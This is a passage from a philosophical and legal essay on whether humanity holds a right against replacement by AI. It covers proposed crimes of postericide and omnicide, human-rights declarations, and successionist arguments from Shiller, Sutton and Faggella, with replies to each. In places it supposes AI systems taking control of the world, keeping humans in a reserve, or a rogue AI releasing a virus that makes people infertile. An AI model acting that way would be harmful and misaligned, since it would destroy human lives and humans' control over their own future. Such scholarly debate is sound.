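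The same would be true after an AI succession. Suppose machines have replaced humanity and built a valuable civilisation, and they could revive human beings from stored genetic material only by dismantling much of it. Cohen's conservatism would then favour keeping that civilisation over bringing humans back, because it protects humanity only while humanity still exists. This limits the argument but is not a reason to dismiss it, since people alive now are deciding before any replacement has happened.

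### What the living need from their successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler considers what humanity's extinction would mean for people who already exist. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of us would be horrified, and much of what we do would seem pointless. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to develop would probably stop.

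Our distress at the collision might be grief for the children and friends who would die in it. To exclude this, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early. James's characters still sink into apathy, and Scheffler finds that believable. It hardly troubles us that everybody now alive will be dead in little more than a century, but the prospect that nobody will come after us troubles us a great deal. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

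Glover's drug takes away the apathy. If people in the infertile world are badly off only because they feel that nothing matters, the drug cures them. But Scheffler's claim is about the value of what they do as well as their mood. On that view, the researcher who cheerfully continues her fifty-year project in an empty world is making a mistake that her good mood hides.

Many activities would still have a point for a last generation, which could eat together, nurse the sick and play jazz. Our concern for the future also seems to have limits. Scheffler discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. The scene is funny because the end of the universe is too remote to affect homework. So the living may need successors for some centuries but not forever. But each generation would have the same need, so there would never be a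 convenient one to stop at.

Handfield thinks that reasons like Scheffler's are the most powerful ones we have for prolonging the species, and he sets them out in a simple model. The well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

Here *pᵢ* stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ(n)* for shared goods, which it gets when later generations continue its projects. The invented figures below show what happens to the generation that might be the last.

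| Situation | Private goods | Shared goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another generation follows | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| No other generation follows | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No other generation follows, but everyone takes Glover's drug | 15 | 0 | 15 |

In the first two rows, the living do better if another generation follows them. Postponing extinction always seems to help them and harms nobody, because the next generation would otherwise not have existed, though it may then have to be the last. In the third row, the drug's extra happiness more than makes up for the lost shared goods. Anyone who still thinks Glover's people are making a mistake must either deny that happiness can compensate for such a loss or appeal to something outside the model, such as the final value Frick attributes to humanity.

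Handfield calls these reasons partial because they depend on people's attachment to their own projects. They can support terrible choices. If the planet became barely habitable, so that the next generation's private goods would come to minus 20, the present generation would still gain its 4 points of shared goods by having children. Handfield expects some distant generation to face this conflict, and thinks it may need great courage to choose to be the last.

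His model also leaves open who the successors must be. If unrelated aliens happened to achieve everything we had hoped our descendants would achieve, that would do nothing for us. He thinks the living need cultural continuity but not necessarily biological descent, which raises the question of whether AI systems could provide that continuity.

### If nobody can complain

In a 2017 paper on what is wrong with human extinction, Finneron-Burns applied contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it, and the grounds for rejection must concern how the act affects individual people. She considers four possible objections to extinction, namely that it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological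 harm such as despair. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist cannot reject anything and the loss of civilisation is not as such a loss to any particular person.

On this view, a nuclear war that killed everybody would plainly be wrong, and so would secretly sterilising people who wanted children. But if everybody knowingly takes Glover's drug, nobody suffers pain, early death or despair, so nobody has grounds for complaint and nothing wrong has happened.

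If we gave the unborn claims based on what they would say if consulted, they would have claims against every couple who stopped at two children, which hardly anyone believes. A better answer is that Scanlon's theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what we owe to one another. He allows that people can have reason not to destroy things such as forests or works of art for the sake of those things, whether or not they owe this to anyone. So Finneron-Burns and Frick may both be right. Glover's last generation would wrong no one but would still have a reason not to choose to be the last.

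Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that a generation that unanimously agreed to end the human race would wrong the earlier people who gave up comfort, and sometimes their lives, for posterity. Its decision would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument has some force, since a soldier who died to save his country was hoping for more than two further generations. But most people who sacrificed themselves for their children wanted those children to live well and decide for themselves, and Glover's people do both. At most, the dead have a complaint whose strength depends on what they hoped for. Even a strong complaint would belong to particular dead people and not to humanity.

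### A reason is not yet a right

Frick's argument gives people a reason to preserve humanity. It does not show that they owe this to humanity, because on Raz's account final value alone does not give anything a right. A vandal who slashes a great painting may fail to respond to its value as he should, but he does not wrong the painting, because it has no interests he could harm.

A defender of humanity therefore needs a further premise to get from value to a right. On the corporate conception, it would be that humanity itself can fare well or badly, and that how it fares matters ultimately. Nebel's version of conservatism has a similar restriction. He thinks we should be biased towards preserving valuable entities for whom things can be good or bad, because we have reason to care about their good. That includes people and perhaps animals, but it includes humanity only if things can be good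 or bad for humanity itself.

Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity has a good of its own, which can conflict with the good of individuals. For example, drastic cuts in consumption might make people alive today worse off but allow humanity to last longer. This shows that what prolongs humanity can be bad for individuals, but not that lasting longer is good *for* humanity. Restoring a cathedral makes it last longer, but isn't good for the cathedral. Lenman's point about childhood and old age also counts against the idea that humanity has its own good. A football club has no natural lifespan either, but it has aims, so we know what it means for the club to do badly. Humanity has no agreed aim to judge it by, so a defender of the corporate conception would have to supply one.

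The collective conception rests on the less ambitious premise that people alive now share an interest in having successors. Scheffler gives a good argument that they do. No single person's interest could oblige the rest of the world to keep humanity going, but the interests of billions might well oblige a government or a company not to end it. This looks like the most promising basis for a right of humanity against replacement, but it fails in the purest version of Glover's case. If everybody has willingly given up the shared goods in return for other goods, the holders of the right have waived it.

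In a real case, some people would almost certainly refuse the drug. Suppose one woman in a thousand does. She has an interest in successors and a right to have children if she can, and nobody may slip the drug into her water. But she cannot demand that the other 999 have children to keep her projects going. A right of humanity to be continued would be alarming if it meant that living people had to bear children for it. It could more plausibly require others not to take away her chance to have children, and perhaps to help keep schools and hospitals open for any children she has.

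The distinction between a reason and a right matters when people consent to being the last generation. A collective right to survive binds people only until its holders waive it. But if humanity has final value, nobody can release us from the reason to preserve it, because we do not owe its preservation to anyone. Even a unanimous vote to take Glover's drug would not remove that reason. Other reasons could still outweigh it, including each person's freedom to decide whether to have children. Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that we can be confident that human survival is good without knowing how good it is. How much people should give up for it may depend on the answer.

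## Proposals to protect humanity itself in law

A judge can do little with a mere reason to preserve humanity unless someone has a legal duty to do so. Several philosophers, lawyers and politicians have tried to establish such a duty by proposing two new international crimes and writing two declarations on what people owe to humankind. None of this is binding law, but anyone who writes such a rule has to decide who the victim would be if humanity ended.

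### Postericide

In *Endangering humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime of postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

For McKinnon, whether humanity is near extinction depends on whether an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that will drive humanity extinct if it continues, and not simply on how many people are left. Our ancestors in Africa may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, and a disease could easily have wiped them out, but that does not mean their extinction was imminent. McKinnon also thinks a very small population might be safe if a benign AI looked after its reproduction. Oddly, it follows that if AI systems ran the world and kept a few thousand healthy, fertile humans in a reserve, humanity would not be near extinction, and the people who had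 arranged this would not be guilty of postericide.

A person commits the crime by creating an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse, even if nobody dies. McKinnon compares this to drunk driving. Legislators base the alcohol limit on how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill people, and a driver over the limit is guilty even if he gets home safely. Many countries punish endangerment this way, but she finds no precedent in international criminal law. The argument for punishing endangerment is unusually good here, because nobody would be left to hold a trial after humanity died out.

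Judges would still have to decide how much danger is too much. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we may set aside exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, we understand how it would happen and see that the conditions for it are building up, and prevention does not cost too much. Climate change fits this test better than AI does. McKinnon put AI among the technological dangers for which there was much less evidence and reliable theory, and a company's lawyers would probably cite that assessment in its defense.

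The accused must also have acted intentionally or recklessly. McKinnon counts people as reckless if they know they are imposing a danger they have no right to impose and do it anyway. Her examples include a narcissistic president who dismisses climate science and wrecks the Paris Agreement, and a corporation that cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere and then collapses, so that the cooling stops and temperatures shoot up. She leaves open who would be guilty in either case. An AI executive would meet the requirement if she released a product believing that it might well kill everyone, but not if she had never seriously considered the possibility. The requirement would not cover most of the slow drift by which AI might replace humanity, because that could happen without anyone involved knowing that they were creating a danger.

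### Why McKinnon relies on security

McKinnon wants to explain the wrong of endangering humanity by pointing to a kind of damage that international criminal law already recognises. She also considers three arguments that it is wrong because extinction would be so bad: humanity has final value, extinction would cut off the growth of knowledge, and living people need successors if they are to go on valuing their own projects. She allows that some of these may be true, but doubts that the ideals behind international criminal law extend to such losses.

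McKinnon therefore relies on human security, which is people's dependable access to what they need for a decent life. A 1994 UN report described it as safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression. Someone who is safe today but cannot count on being safe next year is not secure. An extinction mechanism would take this security away from everyone alive and from anyone born while it was still operating. The victims of postericide are therefore people, so McKinnon does not need to suppose that humanity has interests of its own. She describes humanity as a political community, an idea she takes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, but only to explain who the guilty must answer to, namely other human beings, present and future.

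She also discusses a case in which nobody attacks anybody. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, encourages people to stop having children. McKinnon imagines that it persuades most of the world, and within a century humanity is near extinction, with only a few pockets of people still having children. If each person owed everyone else a duty of security, childless people would be breaking it, and they would have a duty to procreate. McKinnon thinks this can't be right, because the freedom not to have children is a central liberty. Childless people would also be violating their own rights, since they would suffer from the insecurity too. She concludes that security is better understood as a public good, like clean air, than as something each person owes everyone else. We can then say that losing it would be terrible without accusing childless couples of violating anyone's rights.

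This seems the right result for the couples, but it shows how much of McKinnon's case depends on insecurity. The last generations in her story probably grow old in a collapsing society. If AI gradually replaced humanity, machines would care for the last generations and grow their food, and those people might be safer than we are. In that case, someone who had secretly engineered the fall in births would fit her definition of postericide, but her reason for making it a crime would hardly apply. She could reply that people who depend entirely on machines they cannot control are not secure, however well the machines treat them. That reply is good if the machines might change their behaviour, but weaker if they have been reliable for two hundred years.

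### Omnicide

The philosopher Émile Torres proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres wants a separate convention on omnicide and considers it urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could soon allow many governments and private groups to cause human extinction on their own.

Torres argues that omnicide is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and existing law gives this claim a good deal of support. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, murder and extermination are crimes against humanity when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or an organisation. A lone biologist who released a virus designed to kill everyone would not be following such a policy, so a court might have to acquit him of crimes against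 humanity. These crimes can also be much smaller in scale than omnicide, since the massacre of a few hundred villagers may be one.

A law against omnicide would cover the biologist, but not a company that risked everyone's lives for profit. Few people want humanity to end, but many more might accept some risk of it, so a law against postericide would probably cover more of the realistic dangers.

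### Would killing everyone be genocide?

The Genocide Convention does not protect humanity as a group. But omnicide, the killing of all human beings, would destroy every group the Convention does protect, including the French, the Tutsi and the Sikhs. On this argument, omnicide is genocide against all of those groups at once.

Part of the argument is convincing. Someone who wants everybody dead wants the French dead, and would think the plan had failed if the French survived. Their destruction is therefore part of the killer's aim, not merely a foreseen side effect, just as someone who sets out to burn down a whole library means to burn the French books in it.

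The difficulty lies in the words "as such". On the usual reading, the killer must attack the French because they are French, and this killer would have attacked them whatever their nationality. A 2006 appeal judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supports this conclusion. Milomir Stakić had led the Bosnian Serb authorities in the municipality of Prijedor during a campaign against its non-Serb inhabitants, whom the prosecutors wanted to treat as a single victim group. The judges refused, holding that the Convention protects groups with a positive identity of their own, so a person who attacks others for what they are *not* does not target any such group as such. Being human is a positive characteristic, but the treaty does not list it. A prosecutor would therefore probably lose, unless there was evidence that the killer also intended to target particular peoples.

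Even a conviction would show only that the killer had wronged each people, not that humanity had a right to exist apart from theirs. That may be enough for some purposes. If AI companies destroyed the Taromenane along with everyone else, the Taromenane would have a complaint even if the rest of the world had agreed to die out. But if every people freely chose to die out, none of them would have a complaint, so their claims could not add up to one for humanity.

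The table applies the three crimes to five ways humanity might end. The answers are guesses about how a court would reason, since no court has faced such a case.

| What happens | Genocide | Omnicide | Postericide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sect releases a virus to kill everyone | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A government that wants humanity to end secretly sterilises the whole world | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
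| A company knowingly takes a serious risk that its AI will kill everyone | No | No | Yes |
| A company sells AI companions, knowing that births will fall towards zero | No | No | Arguable |
| Couples decide separately to have few children | No | No | No |

### Declarations that name humankind

In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. Article 3 says that present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and that nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life. Few international texts come as close to stating a duty to preserve humanity. The rule against undermining human life's nature and form was probably a response to cloning and genetic engineering, but it would also count against accepting AI as a new form of humanity.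 Article 2 calls for every effort to ensure that future generations, like present ones, can freely choose their political, economic and social systems.

UNESCO's declaration sets out responsibilities and gives humankind no right to any of this. It does not bind states, and a duty to "strive" would be hard to enforce even in a treaty. In *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité*, the former French environment minister Corinne Lepage (2015) calls the UNESCO declaration a historical precursor of her own more ambitious text. President François Hollande had asked her to prepare a declaration of the rights of humankind in time for the Paris climate conference that December.

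Lepage's group gave humanity six rights, which concern a healthy environment, sustainable development, a common heritage, common goods such as air and water, peace, and humanity's freedom to determine its own fate. The group included the continuity of human existence as one of four guiding principles, but not as a right. This is surprising in a text about humanity's rights, but the drafters were thinking mainly of climate change and pollution, and perhaps took it for granted that humanity would want to survive.

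The right to determine humanity's fate may be the most useful of the six in a dispute about AI. If a few companies handed the world over to machines, they would be taking that decision away from everybody else. But humanity's freedom to determine its fate seems to include the freedom to choose its own end. The drafters added that people must take the long term into account, and that present generations may not restrict the choices of future ones. One could argue that choosing to end humanity today would leave future generations with no choices, or that it would restrict nobody's choices because there would be no future generations. The drafters did not settle which reading is right.

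In *The legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mankind*, Le Bris, one of the drafters, explains their thinking. She says that the rights belong to the human community as an autonomous entity and are not a sum of individual rights, which sounds like the corporate conception. She also says that humanity matters no more than its members, who are its essence, which sounds more like the collective one. The declaration includes a duty to guide scientific and technical progress towards the preservation of humans and other species. This clause bears most directly on AI, but Le Bris gives it as an example of a duty with no corresponding right. Humanity would benefit if AI companies obeyed it, but they would not violate any right of humanity's by disobeying it.

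Le Bris argues that giving rights to humanity would have a practical advantage, because someone could sue on its behalf without proving an individual injury. In 2005 Inuit people complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about US greenhouse gas emissions, and the commission dismissed the petition because it did not show how the alleged facts would violate protected rights. Being able to sue for humanity would also help people who objected to a gradual replacement by AI, since each of them might have difficulty showing a personal loss.

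The 2015 declaration is "soft law", which states need not obey but judges may use when interpreting binding rules. Hollande sent it to the UN Secretary-General in April 2016, hoping the General Assembly would adopt it, but the Assembly has not done so. The Barreau de Paris (2017), the Paris bar association, adopted it after the bars of Strasbourg and Marseille, and Lepage (2018) lists universities and environmental organisations among its backers. Their signatures may help spread the idea, but they don't bind any government.

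### Humanity as a victim

Some judges already describe humanity as a victim. When the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had shot prisoners from Srebrenica, in 1996, its judges said that this idea is essential to crimes against humanity. Larry May's *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005) tries to make sense of the idea by comparing humanity to a club. A club has an interest in its members not being harmed, because such harm could damage its reputation or even threaten its existence. May thinks humanity likewise has an interest in individual human beings not being harmed.

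May holds that a serious crime harms humanity only if it is group-based, for example because the attackers choose their victims for belonging to an ethnic group and ignore everything individual about them. McKinnon points out that postericide would fail this test, because someone who endangers everybody does not select victims by nationality or religion. May allows for exceptions, such as the bombing of Hiroshima. But a theory of harm to humanity has a serious weakness if it clearly covers an attack on one small people and only doubtfully covers an attack on the whole species.

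The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman made a more basic criticism in 2004. They argued that although the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, it does not follow that the Nazis harmed humanity itself. "Humanity" can mean the quality of being human or all human beings taken together, and May seems to shift from one meaning to the other. According to Altman and Wellman, May needs the idea of harm to humanity only to explain why foreign judges may interfere in a state's affairs. They offer a simpler explanation, that outsiders may step in when a state commits or permits widespread violations of its people's basic rights, just as they may when parents seriously mistreat their children.

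The political theorist Norman Geras made a similar point in *Crimes Against Humanity*, a published exchange with May about the book. He asked why an international trial should require an injustice to the entire international community when the injustice to the victims is serious enough. May had replied that critics were forgetting that defendants also have rights. Defendants' rights are a reason to be careful about trials, but they do not show that humanity is a victim.

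Altman and Wellman seem to be right about most atrocities, but their approach doesn't help when humanity ends without any violation of individual rights. May's club analogy doesn't help there either. He can say that harming members threatens the club's existence, but this matters to the club only if it already has an interest in continuing to exist, and whether humanity has that interest is the point in dispute. Humanity also can't share the club's interest in its reputation, because there is nobody outside humanity for it to have a reputation with.

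Hannah Arendt, the German-Jewish political thinker who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, gave a different account in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She called genocide "an attack upon human diversity as such". She argued that the Nazis, though they chose the Jews as their victims, attacked all of humanity by claiming a right to decide who should inhabit the world. In her view, humanity consists of many different people who have to share the earth, and the word would be meaningless without their differences. Her account therefore did not need to treat humanity as if it were a single person.

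Arendt's idea explains why the destruction of one people concerns others who have lost nothing themselves. It also applies to anyone who would replace humanity by force, since that person would be claiming to decide who may inhabit the world. It applies less well to a voluntary decline, in which nobody makes that decision for anybody else. A supporter of AI succession might add that new kinds of mind would make the world more diverse. Arendt was writing about human diversity, which would end with humanity, but Altman and Wellman could still ask to whom anybody owes its preservation. Her idea is perhaps most convincing as an account of how people who would replace humanity by force wrong the living, by denying them an equal place in the world.

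### From a people to a species

Even if humanity can be a victim, rights designed for peoples may not suit it. Peoples usually define themselves against other groups, as French-speaking Quebecers do against an English-speaking continent. Humanity also could not exercise external self-determination, because there is no wider society of species for it to join.

Humanity has no outsiders to contrast itself with, but such a contrast explains how we recognise a group, not why the group has rights. The pedestrians in Jones's example would still need safe streets if everyone in the city went on foot. This is a better reply than saying that AI systems might become humanity's first outsiders, because it would be odd if humanity acquired a right to exist only when someone built an intelligent enough machine. The lack of outsiders is therefore a minor problem for the collective conception. It is more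 serious for the corporate conception, because many of its defenders require a strong sense of common identity, which people tend to develop by comparing themselves with others.

Many group rights also exist to protect minorities from majorities. Kymlicka's passengers from the small ship deserve help because the others can outvote and outbid them, whereas humans now control every government and own nearly everything. A group that powerful usually needs limits more than protection. Large nations also have a right of self-determination, so not every group right depends on weakness, but the best arguments for helping a culture survive do. If AI systems came to own most companies and could outbid people for land and energy, humans would be in the passengers' situation and Kymlicka's argument would apply to them, but only after they had lost the position that many of them had hoped to keep. People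 could reasonably ask for safeguards earlier, as the judges in Ecuador required, but they would have to show that a danger that had not yet arrived was serious.

A human majority could also use humanity's rights against small peoples. A government that wanted the oil under the Taromenane's forest might say that humanity needed it. Le Bris would have judges weigh humanity's rights against individual human rights, using tests of necessity and proportionality, rather than let humanity's rights prevail automatically. The same approach would be sensible for the rights of peoples. Still, small peoples have good reason to be wary, since outsiders have often justified taking their land by citing the needs of a larger number of people.

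Humanity has no common culture. People speak about seven thousand languages, and they disagree about religion, family life and which achievements are worth preserving, so a right to the survival of humanity's character would have no agreed content. A right of human beings to continue to exist and make their own cultures would not require that agreement. A people's right to survive is therefore easier to extend to humanity when it protects the group's existence than when it protects its way of life. In Quebec, the population's continued existence is not in doubt, and the dispute is about which language people will speak.

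### Who may speak or decide for humanity

Humanity has no government, but under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf in one limited area, the minerals of the deep seabed. The convention gives the rights in those minerals to mankind as a whole. In 2011 the Law of the Sea tribunal advised that the Authority could claim compensation for damage to the seabed beyond national waters, and that each state party might also be able to.

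Le Bris observes that on most other matters, states have to act for themselves and for humanity at the same time. She expects them to be torn between the two and to go to court selectively or not at all, so she would give private organisations a larger role. One of her examples is the Urgenda Foundation, which sued the Netherlands with 886 individuals and in 2015 won an order requiring the country to cut its emissions. The drafters also suggested the option of making humanity a legal person. Le Bris thinks the law could allow this, but she is wary of a single institution claiming to embody humanity, which she describes with a borrowed phrase, "global Leviathan".

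These arrangements allow somebody to bring a claim for humanity, but giving up humanity's existence would require much more authority. A guardian may sue on behalf of a child but cannot agree to the child's death. The UN General Assembly would be poorly suited to make such a decision, since its members are governments and Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A world referendum would at least let people say what they wanted. But a losing minority could not get its future back, and the organisers would have to decide whether people under eighteen, who would live with the result longest, could vote.

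Lepage's group defined humanity as including past, present and future generations. If that is right, the people alive at any one time are only part of humanity, which holds the right, and they have no authority to end humanity. On the collective conception, only the living hold the right, but it is not obvious that a majority of them could waive a right they hold jointly with the rest. On both views, nobody can at present consent to replacement on humanity's behalf, so a company could not defend itself by citing a treaty, an opinion poll or the satisfaction of its customers.

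### Raz's conditions applied to humanity

Raz's first requirement is that human interests justify the duty. Living people have an interest in having successors who will carry on what they care about, and in having some say over whether humanity continues. AI companies and governments could damage both interests without killing anyone.

People must also have these interests as members of the group, and the good they have an interest in must be public within it. A human future is public in this sense, because nobody can keep it to himself and one person's hopes for it do not use it up. It is less clear that people want it *as human beings*. A Tuvaluan grandmother may want Tuvaluan descendants, and a Catholic may want the Church to last, without either thinking much about the species. But all such hopes depend on there being people in the future, so anyone who holds them has an interest in humanity's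 survival, whether or not they would describe it that way.

Finally, one person's interest must not be enough on its own to justify the duty. People's interest in having successors meets this condition, because it would take the wishes of a great many people to oblige governments to restrain a profitable industry. One person's interest in staying alive is already enough to forbid killing, so a group right adds most in cases where nobody dies early.

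If this is right, the living jointly have a pro tanto claim against replacement. They can demand that governments and companies not end humanity without their agreement, and not reduce births by deceiving people or making family life unaffordable. They can also demand that nobody take an irreversible step towards replacement before people have had a fair chance to refuse it. Raz's conditions don't require whoever owes a duty to be outside the group that holds the right, so companies and officials can owe these duties even though they are themselves part of humanity.

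The claim is against replacement by AI, not against AI in general, so it would rarely prevent people from using AI to develop a new medicine or make a better forecast. It would not entitle people to destroy AI systems that had interests of their own if both could coexist, and it could not oblige anyone to have children.

The claim would also weaken if fewer people cared whether anyone came after them. If a billion people were alive in 2200 but only ten thousand of them cared, their shared interest might no longer be enough to oblige everyone else to change course.

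## Proposals for AI to succeed humanity

Most people may want other humans to come after them, but some philosophers and technologists think people shouldn't insist on it. They argue that AI systems could live better lives than people do, or make better use of the universe, so demanding a human future is selfish or prejudiced. If they are right, the shared interest behind humanity's claim deserves little respect.

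### The case for succession

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument for replacing humanity with AI in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will one day be able to build minds that match human minds in every morally relevant way, including the capacity for joy, love and philosophical puzzlement. He also assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not happiness, so people age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Artificial beings would not need to have these flaws.

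Shiller's moral argument starts from cases like climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves a little if the people of 2200 would then have much worse lives, even though those people would owe their existence to the bad policy, since a different energy policy would change who meets whom and has children. He thinks the same must hold for benefits. If our choices determine who will exist in the far future, we can only choose between groups who will live better or worse lives, rather than make particular people better or worse off. A duty not to choose the worse group is then hard to separate from a reason to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

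He argues that if we can give future generations much better lives with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if those generations are artificial. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and he thinks artificial beings could do more with them. He concludes that once we can build such beings, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

Shiller rules out forcing the change on living people, and nobody would have to die early. Humanity could die out gradually over several generations, living alongside artificial beings. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse to go along with the change. He answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth by saying that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them.

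The argument seems weakest where it moves from choosing between possible people to choosing AI systems over people. Shiller compares his view with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. But someone can accept that principle without thinking a couple should give up having a child so that strangers can have a happier one. Applying it to AI requires already regarding AI systems as our children. Replacement may also harm living people too much to meet Shiller's own condition. It would if Scheffler is right about how much people's projects depend on successors, and if most people want those successors to be human.

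Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who did much of the founding work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession will happen whether or not anyone argues for it. He reasoned in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He says in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He regards succession as one of the great stages in the universe's history, in which designed things take over from things that merely copy themselves.

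Sutton also counts augmented humans as possible successors, so his conclusion covers more than replacement by AI. The first step of his argument is open to doubt, because states phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government. And even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it welcome, just as it does not make old age welcome. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession is coming because nobody has the power to stop it, the people who object will not have chosen it.

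Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, is more selective about what should replace us. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", which would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". According to Vox, he told the symposium that consciousness is like a flame that humanity carries as a torch. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience we can't imagine, we should perhaps let it. His podcast, The Trajectory, has featured others with similar views. According to its summary of an episode with the astronomer Martin Rees, he thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species.

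Faggella's standard would rule out many AI systems, including any that felt nothing, so it gives a reason for caution as well as ambition. But the word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability, which few of us believe about people. A chess champion, for example, does not matter more than her less capable brother. The torch comparison also supports less than Faggella wants, because one torch can light another and keep burning. The wish to spread consciousness is therefore a reason to create new minds, but not a reason for humanity to end unless resources run short.

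The charge of prejudice is best known from a remark that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made to Elon Musk. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told a jury in April 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for worrying about the dangers of AI. In the fuller version in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page says it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as AI survived. The story, which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls "oft-told", is Musk's account, and he gave it while suing OpenAI for abandoning the mission he says the insult inspired. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing a similar argument between the two men, which makes it likely that Page said something of the kind, though not that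 he said he would accept AI wiping out humanity.

### Attachment to one's own kind

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the essay for Vox, replies that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank humans and machines. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. She accepts that humanity can change. People have been changing themselves at least since farming altered their diet and jaws, and she criticises humanists who look for value only in humans as they exist now. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept.

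This is a good reply to anyone who talks as if the universe prefers one outcome to another. But conscious AI systems would be valuable to themselves too, so the reply favours humans less than it may seem to. If the universe has no preference, humans and these AI systems would still each care about their own existence, and we would still need to know what they owe each other.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery is more direct about her partiality towards humans. She concedes that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to defend. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for kinder and happier strangers, and she thinks successionists ask people to do something similar on a larger scale. She could accept very gradual change, even into something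 quite unlike us, if each generation grew out of the one before and endorsed the change. She would also want a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

Shiller anticipates this kind of reply. He finds attachment to our species understandable, but says that such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex or race, and that a fair judge of his argument would set them aside. The comparison has some force, since an inborn preference can be a bad one. But partiality seems acceptable within limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education even when another child would benefit more from the money, though he may not steal the other child's school fees. Cohen's bias towards what we already cherish is a similar kind of partiality.

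A preference, even an acceptable one, is not a right. If Ana would like the future to be human and Ben would like it to belong to machines, each has a reason to work for the future they want, but their preferences alone don't put the other under a duty. If people's shared interest in having human successors is important enough to give them a group right, Ben has a duty not to end humanity, whatever he prefers. Similarly, a mining executive has to keep out of the Taromenane's forest even if he finds their way of life pointless.

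A group right also doesn't depend on anybody else sharing the attachment. Australia can respect Tuvaluans' self-determination without caring more about them than about Australians, and Tuvaluans don't have to prove that they are better than anyone. Likewise, an AI system with no fondness for people could recognise their claim to continue. This is a better answer to the charge of speciesism than Panickssery's, because it doesn't require humans to matter more than other beings. Any group whose members had similar interests could make the same claim, including a group of AI systems.

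A right protects only interests weighty enough to restrict what others may do, which may be less than people want. Someone attached to humanity might hope, for example, that it will settle every galaxy and stay in charge forever. How much a right protects depends on how the replacement happens.

### Killing and forced sterilisation

Killing or forcibly sterilising people to replace them is plainly wrong. Individual rights are enough to explain why, and Shiller agrees that nobody may do either. Better successors wouldn't justify the killing, since hardly anyone thinks a government may kill an unhappy population to make room for happier settlers. Some successionists are less careful than Shiller. A biologist at the symposium told Samuel that AI should take control of its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of humans would survive.

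A group claim would still add something. Suppose a rogue AI system releases a virus that makes everyone under fifty infertile and has no other effect. The people it makes infertile have suffered a terrible injury. A woman of seventy who never wanted children is physically unharmed, but she has spent her life restoring an old orchard and training apprentices to look after it, and now there will be nobody to take over from them. She seems to have a complaint of her own, and the right to control one's body doesn't explain it. Her complaint rests on an interest she shares with everyone else who hoped for successors. Even if the system's makers paid generous damages to all the infertile people, they would not have addressed her complaint.

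### Losing control while living on

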